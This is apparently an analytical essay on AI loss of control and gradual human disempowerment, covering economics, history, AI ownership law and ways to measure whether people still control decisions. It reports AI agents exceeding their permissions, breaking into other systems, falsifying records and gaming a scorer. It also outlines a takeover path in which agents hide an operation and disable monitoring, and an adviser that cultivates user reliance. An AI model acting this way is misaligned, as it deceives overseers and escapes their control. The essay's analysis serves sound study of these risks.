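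Nobody has published a reliable count of such incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the allegations and objects to being singled out for a risk the whole industry faces. These figures are compatible, because an episode under examination may turn out to be harmless and one agent can affect several organisations.

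The lawsuit treats the company as responsible for its agents' actions, much as the Platform Work Directive treats an app's orders as coming from the app's owner. Some people have also begun to see machine intentions where there are none. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the Homeland Security secretary repeated a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible. The companies and officials traced the failures to insufficient network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

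### From an agent to a society

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without help. They also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests.

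Over the summer, agents kept a joint project going for days, worked on ways to falsify the record of it, and broke into the systems of the company that ran them. Their abilities were greater than many people had assumed in February, but OpenAI shut them down once it found out, so people could still regain control. In September, a United Nations scientific panel set a lower threshold for loss of control, defining it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI lost control of its agents in July by the panel's definition, but not by the one Bengio's group used.

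Cotra thinks the gap could close quickly. In her personal view, the July incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months before to a full AI takeover. She describes a possible path to takeover. Agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do by early 2027. They disable the monitoring that would expose it and draw in later, more capable models. The company hands over more and more of its work until the agents control it. By then, governments and armies depend on the company's systems, and the agents can seize power.

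If each step had a 70% chance of following the one before, the whole path would have about a 17% chance. Those odds are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real ones. The July agents did not attempt the first step in Cotra's sense, because they were trying to fool a scorer and gave little thought to hiding from people. Cotra replies that agents with a slightly different focus could easily have hidden much better. That is a fair warning about the next incident, but it concerns an aim the July agents did not have.

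OpenAI lost control of some agents and part of its computing systems for several days, and Hugging Face lost control of some servers. No election, budget or food supply depended on these systems, and people could reverse what had happened. The incidents are therefore very weak evidence that machines control a society.

They are better evidence against the claim that a machine only pursues what somebody asked it to, which is a common reason for thinking that machines could never control society. A company that gives agents a goal now has to check which goal they are pursuing, and it may already have handed over the work it would need to do to check. Wijk and colleagues had more material than people could read in the time available, so they had AI agents analyse most of it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

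## Could people lose control once machines do nearly all the work?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke their instructions, but people might also lose control of a society whose machines all do as they are told. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen as machines replace people in one kind of work after another. In the process they describe, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, and no machine ever seizes power. Their argument runs as follows:

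1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If machines supply the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
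4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, machines may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it easier to lose influence over the rest.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

One of the paper's examples is a cup of coffee. Growers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want to be paid, so they don't need to care about the people who drink it. Customers can afford it mainly because they earn wages themselves. If machines did all the work, customers would have no wages to spend, and companies would have less reason to serve them.

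States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A police officer can refuse to fire into a crowd, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup. Machines that patrolled and fought would remove both restraints. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit told CBS News that states which don't need their citizens are "less likely to be democratic". On rivalry between states, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country's power will depend on its stock of AI chips, where it once depended on wealth and population, because AI agents turn capital into labour.

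A less familiar argument is that people could lose control of culture. Ideas have always depended on people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began presenting itself as "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm and spread because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that culture could continue without people.

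Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread from one of the three systems to another through the same connections that might keep them in check, such as state regulation of companies and public pressure on the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. The competition that Dafoe describes also makes it hard for a firm or a country to opt out.

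### Losing a share and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may even get richer, but they control less and less of what happens. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

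The paper treats even the comfortable outcome as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals it had chosen. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* disagrees, and describes a peaceful future in which people and AI systems share power and both benefit. Whether sharing power would be good is a separate question from whether it would happen, so people can accept the forecast without being alarmed by it.

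### An economy of 100 units

A hypothetical economy shows how people who lose wages could also lose influence. Suppose it produces 100 units of income a year. Workers earn 60, so the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, is 60%. The other 40 goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings and land. Machines then take over most of the work, and workers earn 10 while owners of capital receive 90. Total income stays at 100 to keep the arithmetic simple. The state taxes all income at 25%. After tax, people spend all their wages and a third of their income from capital, and invest the rest.

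Who owns the capital makes a large difference. In one version, a few families own all of it and everyone else (the "ordinary households") lives on wages, while in the other, every household owns an equal share.

| | Few owners, labour share 60% | Few owners, labour share 10% | Equal owners, labour share 60% | Equal owners, labour share 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary households' income after tax | 45 | 7.5 | 75 | 75 |
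| Their spending | 45 | 7.5 | 55 | 30 |
| Spending by all households | 55 | 30 | 55 | 30 |
| Tax they pay, out of 25 | 15 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Output lost if a tenth of workers strike for a year | about 6 | about 1 | about 6 | about 1 |

With few owners, ordinary households' share of household spending falls from 82% to 25%, so companies have much less reason to make what these households want. Their share of the tax falls from 60% to 10%. The state still collects 25 units of tax, but it would lose little revenue if ordinary households stopped earning.

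The strike figures rest on a standard result in economics. If companies pay workers roughly what the last hour of work adds to output, a small percentage fall in labour reduces output by that percentage times the labour share. A 10% fall in labour therefore reduces output by about 6% when the labour share is 60%, and by about 1% when the labour share is 10%.

Equal ownership preserves people's influence through spending and tax. Households still receive 75 units after tax and still pay all the tax. They spend less in the last column only because the example assumes that people invest most of their income from capital, and they could choose to spend more. Equal ownership does not make strikes more powerful, however. A strike costs about 1 unit whoever owns the machines, because its effect depends on how easily employers can do without the strikers.

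If the last 10 units of wages go to people who keep the power stations running, and all of them walk out, output could fall close to zero. But workers can overestimate how badly employers need them. In August 1981 nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike kept a reduced flight schedule going.

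People who own the machines can also threaten to shut them down. Shareholders can do this only if their shares carry votes. Many people own shares through pension funds whose managers vote on their behalf, so a country could spread the income from capital widely while leaving control of the capital with a few managers.

Governments could also leave ownership concentrated and redistribute the income. To bring ordinary households back to 45 units after tax, the state would have to pay them 37.5 units a year, which would mean raising the tax on capital income from 25% to about 67%. Households would then have as much income as before, but five-sixths of it would come from the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who relied on employers for their income would now rely on the state, which would gain power over them.

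Alaska has tried a mild version of this. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor roughly halved the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so. His successor won office in 2018 promising full payments, but the legislature has kept paying less than the old formula would give. Although Alaskans could still vote on who ran the state, they could not make it keep paying them in full.

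If the economy with few owners grew tenfold while the labour share fell to 10%, ordinary households would have 75 units after tax instead of 45. They would be richer but disempowered in relative terms, because they would account for only a quarter of household spending. If the prices of food, housing and energy then doubled, 75 units would buy less of these things than the original 45 did, and the loss could become absolute.

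### Do rulers share power with people they need?

The argument also rests on the historical claim that rulers gave people schools, rights and votes because they needed people's work, taxes and service in war. Countries that depend on oil income offer a natural test of this claim, since their governments need little from their citizens.

The political scientist Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil governments can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that comparing different countries proves little, because oil countries might have been autocracies anyway. They followed individual countries over as much as two centuries and found no tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals.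 Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only from about 1980, after governments had taken over the oil industry from foreign companies.

If that is right, the outcome depends on whether the income goes straight to the state. The research also mostly concerns autocracies that failed to become democracies, whereas Kulveit's argument concerns democracies that might stop being democratic. There are few such cases, and their outcomes differ. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while relying largely on oil, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

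The history of the vote is just as mixed. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote". Nearly all Swedish men gained the vote within a decade. Britain gave it to almost all adult men in 1918, after a war that had conscripted millions of them. But Prussia conscripted its men for a century while weighting their votes by the taxes they paid. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, though their work was surely as necessary.

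Economists disagree about why elites extended the vote. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that they did it to prevent revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found support for this in Europe between 1820 and 1938, where governments were more likely to widen the vote after revolutions abroad. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico think many members of Britain's elite wanted reform because a larger electorate would push politicians to build sewers instead of handing out favours. The evidence from schooling is also doubtful. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's work for the idea that states educated the people they depended on, but she found that rulers often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

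Needing people can also be a reason to enslave them. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population and made labour scarce across the continent. Peasants in much of western Europe used the shortage to win higher wages and escape serfdom, but lords in much of eastern Europe eventually responded by tying peasants more tightly to the land. Cotton planters in the American South also depended heavily on their workers, and they kept them enslaved.

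Being needed helped the coal miners of 1912 because they could withhold their work. Enslaved workers could be whipped for stopping work, while Swedish conscripts could petition parliament and had the support of unions. The premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore too simple as a general law of history, but correcting it doesn't overturn the conclusion, because workers whom a machine can replace gain no power by refusing to work. They would also be safer from forced labour, though a ruler with no use for them would have less reason to keep them fed.

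### The missing resistance

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios describe only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. He expects a fight, in which people whose living depends on the AI industry could form one political bloc and people who have lost jobs or independence could form another. The second bloc would include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced in the past. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI.

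His historical examples include the Luddites, who destroyed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Both were defeated at the time. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime and sent thousands of troops against the Luddites. But the Swing riots had a lasting political effect. Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and found that places with more of them elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act followed a year later. It gave the labourers no votes, but it shows that people whom machines were replacing could still frighten voters into political change.

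Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people can frighten the powerful only while the police and army are human. They expect AI surveillance to let governments predict and stop unrest before it becomes dangerous. Jedlička thinks this forecast leads them to pass over revolution too quickly, and they do give revolution only a few sentences. But their argument suggests that resistance has its best chance early, while strikes still hurt employers and soldiers can still refuse orders. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI through a strike in 2023, when studios could not yet make films without them.

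The early stages may also be when people least want to resist. An article in The New Republic describes a software engineer who passed instructions between AI coding agents, reviewed the results, and seemed proud to call himself an AI manager. According to the article, earlier concentrations of capital provoked workers to organise, but people who experience the loss of their skills as a promotion may not.

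### Slow adoption and the work of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this view exaggerates how different AI is from earlier technology. In the slides for their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and people and institutions adapt. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. The gap between them is large because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it will be useful.

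Adaptation is usually the slowest stage in the spread of a new technology. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electricity brought large gains to American factories only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around small motors on each machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adaptation to AI to take decades too, which would give laws and institutions time to adjust.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption is also a weak objection to Kulveit's argument, which describes a gradual process. If each small step makes the next harder to reverse, people could still lose control even if the process took 50 years instead of 5. Extra time helps only if they use it to build protections that don't depend on their labour.

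As machines took over physical work, more people came to operate and supervise them. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI by specifying tasks, monitoring systems and checking results. If so, the people still at work in the invented economy could be the hardest to replace. They could halt that economy by walking out, even if their pay were a small part of national income.

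This is plausible as long as the people overseeing the machines really control them. The people who tested Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands, so employers might soon doubt that such overseers are worth paying. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep close human oversight to fall behind those that don't. Laws could preserve the jobs by requiring a person's signature, but people whose signatures add nothing to the work would have little bargaining power.

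### The tasks that remain

Many economists think the tasks machines cannot do will limit the effect of automating the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that workers can keep a large share of income even when machines perform nearly every task, if the remaining tasks are essential and have no good substitute.

Suppose making a product takes 100 tasks, all of them necessary, and a person costs 1 unit per task. Machines then start doing 90 of the tasks at 0.1 units each. The product now costs 9 units for machines and 10 for people, so workers receive 53% of the cost. If the machines become ten times cheaper, their 90 tasks cost 0.9 units and the workers' share rises to 92%, although workers still do the same ten tasks. If machines next take nine of those ten tasks, the workers' share falls to about 50%, and it reaches zero only when machines do the last task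 too.

The example assumes that wages stay the same, but they might fall if everyone who used to do the other 90 tasks competed for the last 10. Demand for the cheaper product could help, as it did for the factory weavers. New work may also appear. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had a kind of job that did not exist in 1940.

Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. Their paper includes a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. So the disagreement is mainly about whether some essential tasks will always need people. If none do, Pascual Restrepo (2025) argues, people might still work, but nobody would pay them more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and their share of a growing economy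 would approach zero.

People may keep some jobs, such as priest, nurse or athlete, because customers insist on a human. That would keep people employed, but it wouldn't give them the same power, because a strike by footballers, for example, wouldn't cut off a society's electricity.

### Living off the machines

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people could keep their influence by owning the machines if their labour lost its value. He writes that humanity would become a class of rentiers, people who live on what they own and contribute almost nothing, much like the landowning aristocracies of the past. England's aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and political power, and lost their position to entrepreneurs without anyone confiscating their estates.

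The example supports him less than it seems to, because the aristocrats kept their wealth and power for a long time. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, a century after Watt's engine. Their wealth declined when cheap imported grain reduced farm rents. The House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911. The aristocrats also had so much of their wealth in land that they were poorly diversified, whereas a family that owned a small part of every company would gain from whichever industry grew.

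Even so, owners can fall behind if they spend a larger share of their income than others do. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth, and companies run by AI systems hold the other 10% for their own purposes. Both earn a 10% return each year. The people spend 4 percentage points of that return and reinvest 6, while the companies reinvest everything. After about 60 years each side holds half, although nobody has taken anything from the people and they are about 30 times richer than when they started. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay makes a similar point about the aristocrats and asks whether such a loss of relative power is really so bad.

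The more immediate danger may be that a few people own nearly everything, which would leave control of society in their hands. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, points out that some of the fastest-growing AI companies have sold their shares privately to investors such as sovereign rulers, rather than ordinary savers. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have usually caught up by combining their cheap labour with foreign machinery and knowledge. Trammell concludes that under full automation a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

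### Can a machine own anything?

The AI-run companies in that calculation do not exist, partly because the law does not currently let an AI system own property or sign a contract in its own right. Luna could spend $100,000, but the money belonged to Andon. However much work machines do, the income goes to people, or to companies, charities and states that people run. Owners can sell the machines, replace them or spend the profits on something else. Legal ownership is therefore one of the strongest remaining barriers to machines gaining control, even if they do all the work.

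Companies can own property, so an AI system might act through one. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that software partly governs. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under existing American law a person could set up a company, write rules that hand its decisions to a program, and then withdraw. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept the result.

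*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public register would name its human owners, and each official act would need a digital certificate. The AI manager could give its assistants narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100.

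A-corps are meant to make AI agents accountable. Agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so it may be impossible to tell which one caused an accident. An A-corp would still exist afterwards, and a court could seize its assets. Arbel and colleagues expect its managers to take care, because losing money would make it harder for them to achieve their goals. This reasoning assumes that AI systems pursue goals consistently over time, but not that they are conscious.

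They also consider whether A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They answer that the profits from automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. They add that people would keep their votes and could ban AI from critical industries. Kulveit and colleagues doubt the assumption behind this reply, that votes will still have power when the state no longer needs the voters.

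Human ownership also gives some protection. If an A-corp's managers pursued aims its owner disliked, the owner could take out the money and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues note that the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to pay its AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. After doing this for 30 years, an owner might still be entitled to stop but be unwilling to bear the loss.

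### What the figures show

Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at about 60% and call it remarkably stable for over a century. But in the official series for American businesses outside farming, it fell from about 63% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization estimated the worldwide share at about 52% in 2024, 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004.

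AI cannot have caused most of the fall in labour's share of income, because much of the American decline came before 2015. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Consumer spending stayed close to 70% of American national income. Pensions, government payments, dividends and borrowing evidently made up for the lost wages, so a lower labour share does not automatically reduce household spending.

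Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement of American workers, but that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employers may be using AI for tasks they used to give beginners. If so, they are also training fewer beginners to become the experienced workers they will later need to check the machines.

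If the labour share kept falling at the pace seen in America since 2000, it would take about another 120 years to reach 10%. That is some reason to doubt that the invented economy is close, but the decline may not be steady. In the example of the 100 tasks, workers still received 92% of the cost when machines did 90 of them, but would receive nothing once machines did the last 10.

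## How could one tell whether control has passed to machines?

To tell whether people are in control, one has to look at who can settle decisions and whether people could take back the ones they have handed over. In 2026, researchers proposed ways to examine both. The labour share is not a reliable test, because it could fall to 10% in a society that people still governed, or stay at 60% in one where software made every important decision.

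### Counting the groups that can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into one decision. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher, both at RAND, an American research institute. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a collective choice if its members agree.

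On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members can decide the outcome, so they form a decisive coalition. Any four do too, but one of them could leave without changing the result. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left, so the committee has 10 minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If one member alone is decisive, that member is a dictator, as *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) shows for the related problem of combining several parties' beliefs.

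Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The committee's power is spread evenly, since each member belongs to 6 of the 10 minimal coalitions. Each of these coalitions has three members, all human.

The membership changes as AI systems replace people on the committee.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
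| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four of the five seats and any three of them can pass whatever they like. After the second, the three remaining people must all agree to decide anything without the machines. After the third, the AI systems can decide everything if they agree, and people need the vote of at least one of them to pass anything. A fall in the number of all-human coalitions therefore gives some warning before people lose their majority.

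The voting rule also matters. If the committee needed four votes to act, the two people left after the third replacement could still block any proposal.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce people's power over decisions: people can lose roles, AI systems can gain them, or AI systems can control which options people see. Replacing a committee member with an AI system does the first two at once, but either can happen alone. If two members of a five-person committee retire and nobody takes their seats, the remaining three people have three minimal coalitions of two members each, which are smaller than before but still all human.

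In another version, all five people stay and the committee gains four AI members. Winning now takes five of the nine votes. Only 1 of the 126 minimal coalitions is all human, and it needs all five people to agree. If a fifth AI member joins, the people can no longer decide anything alone, even though all five still have their seats.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every member of that coalition can block any decision, and nobody outside it can affect one. Moon and Boudreaux connect this state with irreversible loss and suggest monitoring how far a society is from it. But the end state is rule by machines only if the coalition consists of machines. An absolute monarch is also such a coalition, as are five people who run everything by unanimous vote.

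### Options that never reach the vote

Counting a committee's members is a poor test of who is in control when software chooses the options. Suppose five people decide what to build on a piece of empty land. Residents send in 40 proposals, and a program cuts them to a shortlist of flats, a warehouse and a car park. All five members would have preferred a park, but the program dropped it because earlier committees usually chose buildings that brought in rent. The committee votes unanimously for the flats.

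The committee still has the 10 minimal coalitions it had before it began using the program, each with three human members, so nothing has changed by any of the three measures. Yet even all five members together could not have chosen the park, because they can only choose between the options they are given. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three routes, since people would not know about the options that the AI had excluded.

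A program can even steer a committee without hiding anything, if it controls the order of the votes. Suppose two members of a committee of five prefer a park to a school and a school to flats. Two others prefer the school, then the flats, then the park. The fifth prefers the flats, then the park, then the school. The park beats the school by 3 votes to 2, the school beats the flats by 4 to 1, and the flats beat the park by 3 to 2.

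A committee choosing between a park, a school and flats might vote on two of them first, then put the winner against the third. If it starts with the park against the school, the park wins but then loses to the flats. If it starts with the school against the flats, it ends up with the park, and if it starts with the flats against the park, it ends up with the school. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result, even though people cast every vote.

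An auditor could look for filtering by showing the committee a few randomly chosen rejected proposals each month and counting how often the members prefer one of them to everything on the shortlist. The auditor could also check whether any member can bring a rejected proposal back.

Advice can have a similar effect on one person who sees every option and is free to refuse. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who acts on an AI's advice some fraction of the time, ε. Reliance fades with disuse at a rate δ, and each message builds it up at a rate η:

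new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

If δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a person who starts by ignoring the advice follows it 10% of the time after one round, about 37% after five and about 54% after ten. The rate levels off at two-thirds. These values of δ and η are invented, but a single check at launch would miss most of a change this gradual.

Oberman also finds that an adviser rewarded for approval in each round may gain by cultivating reliance, provided the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the adviser's best strategy includes cultivating reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. Wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes the incentive. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks another road. I therefore don't expect its exact thresholds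 to hold for real people, but the finding is a good reason to keep measuring after launch.

### Signs of lost control in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for individual loss of control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software designed to protect users' privacy. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

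One example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the resident that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure them into caring less about it. It might also write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

A transcript seldom shows what someone values or did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower its user. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort beliefs, which they found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand (fewer than 1,500 in the sample). About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, which may make disempowerment more likely. Potential disempowerment was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

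Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others seemed to send romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them. There was also some evidence of actual harm, including users who regretted sending such messages and users who acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed.

The researchers also found that, among conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The cause is unclear, though the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its model to please users in the short term might make the problem worse.

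The data come from a consumer product made by Anthropic, which employed the two lead researchers at the time of the study. Other chatbots may attract different users or respond to them differently. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person's growing reliance over months, the process Oberman models. A rate of one in a thousand is hard to judge without knowing how often a friend's advice has the same effects.

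Even perfect figures of this kind would not show who controls a society. Someone who lets Claude write their love letters has lost some control over their own life, but the letters don't affect any budget or election. Machines could also run a country's courts and banks while its people had only accurate, helpful conversations with chatbots.

Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that standard, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. But the same loss could matter a great deal to a society that wants to be able to do without its machines.

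The individual and collective problems can still overlap. If thousands of residents let an AI write their comments about the forest, and its drafts all lean the same way, the council may come away with a picture of public opinion that hardly anyone shares. Sharma and colleagues see a similar danger in the workplace, where people assisted by AI might outcompete those without it even if the results reflect human values less well.

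### Could people take the decisions back?

Coalitions show who can decide now, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds a condition about the future. It defines permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and realistic means of restoring it. People might still be alive and prosperous after such a loss. Delegating to machines does not prove that it has happened, because people may keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the machines and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

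Boudreaux told RAND that restoring human control might fail because AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills they needed, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated. His team is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making. Such an audit could test whether restoration is realistic by checking whether overrides succeed, how long it takes to revert to human control, whether enough people can still do the work, and whether anyone can change the aim.

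Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. But a falling rate could mean that the machine has improved, so an auditor would have to plant errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Suppose the auditor adds 50 bad recommendations to a benefits office's usual 5,000. Staff reject 40 of them, but in five of those cases the software has already stopped the payment and nobody can restart it in time. So 35 of the 50 needed overrides succeed, or 70%.

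The time it takes to revert matters mainly in relation to how long people can wait. If the office needs eight weeks to go back to paying claims without its software, and claimants run out of money after two, its right to switch the software off is of little practical use. Keeping an older system ready might cut the delay to one week.

The office also needs enough people who can pay claims by hand. If that takes 30 trained staff and only 12 remain, a written emergency plan will not help. A one-day rehearsal each year would reveal the shortage and show whether the 12 can still do it well.

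Finally, somebody must be able to give the machine a different aim and see the results change. If the council decides that paying people quickly matters more than catching every small overpayment, waiting times should fall. If they don't fall, the council has formal authority but does not control the machine. If only the software company can change the aim, the council may have lost control to other people rather than to the machine.

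Such checks can show that the office is still able to take the work back, or that doing so is becoming slower and more expensive from one test to the next. They cannot prove that a loss is permanent, because an office that fails a rehearsal this year might train 18 more people by next year.

### A rubber stamp and a power grid

Suppose the five-member committee keeps all its human members, but they approve whatever a program recommends. All 10 minimal coalitions consist entirely of humans, so the committee gets a perfect score on the coalition measures. But if the auditor plants 50 bad recommendations, the members approve all 50.

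People who always approve a machine's recommendations still have their votes and could start refusing, if they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The sociologist James Coleman (1968) concluded in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* that analysing formal power, the power that rules give people, is useful for predicting their behaviour but is not enough to do so.

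The usual military safeguard is to require human approval before a machine uses lethal force. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that this approval comes far too late in the process, when an AI is already seeking permission for a particular strike. A person who sees only that final request has presumably had no part in deciding which targets to consider.

A well-run automatic power grid gives the opposite result. Its operators catch planted faults and regularly rehearse a restart by hand, and when its board changes the aim, the software works towards the new one. Someone who looked only at the moment-to-moment choice of which power stations to run might still conclude that the grid had reached the end state, because the only minimal coalition for that choice consists of a single machine.

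People have also limited what the software may do. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives the example of grid operators who decide which actions an automatic system may take without human approval. The paper studies how to derive a group's consent from its members' consent when the group only has to rule out indefensible options and can leave the final choice open. Operators who set such limits control the machine's options, unlike the committee, which chose from options the shortlisting program had set.

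In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) modelled the growing use of AI in an electrical grid. They found that it could make the grid less efficient if enough participants used AI, nothing constrained the available actions and clearly inefficient decisions were possible.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for critical infrastructure, military uses and democratic government. Requiring this for every decision about which power station to run would slow the grid down, and the people added would probably become another rubber stamp. The rule makes more sense for decisions about the grid's aims and limits. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. The grid would probably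 pass that test, but the committee's weakness would probably show.

### What the measures leave open

In the table, an AI system that takes a seat counts as a separate member. But suppose a company's founder fills three of the five seats with AI systems that always vote as she wishes. The same arrangement of seats can then be described as giving the machines a decisive coalition, or as giving the founder three votes and making her a dictator.

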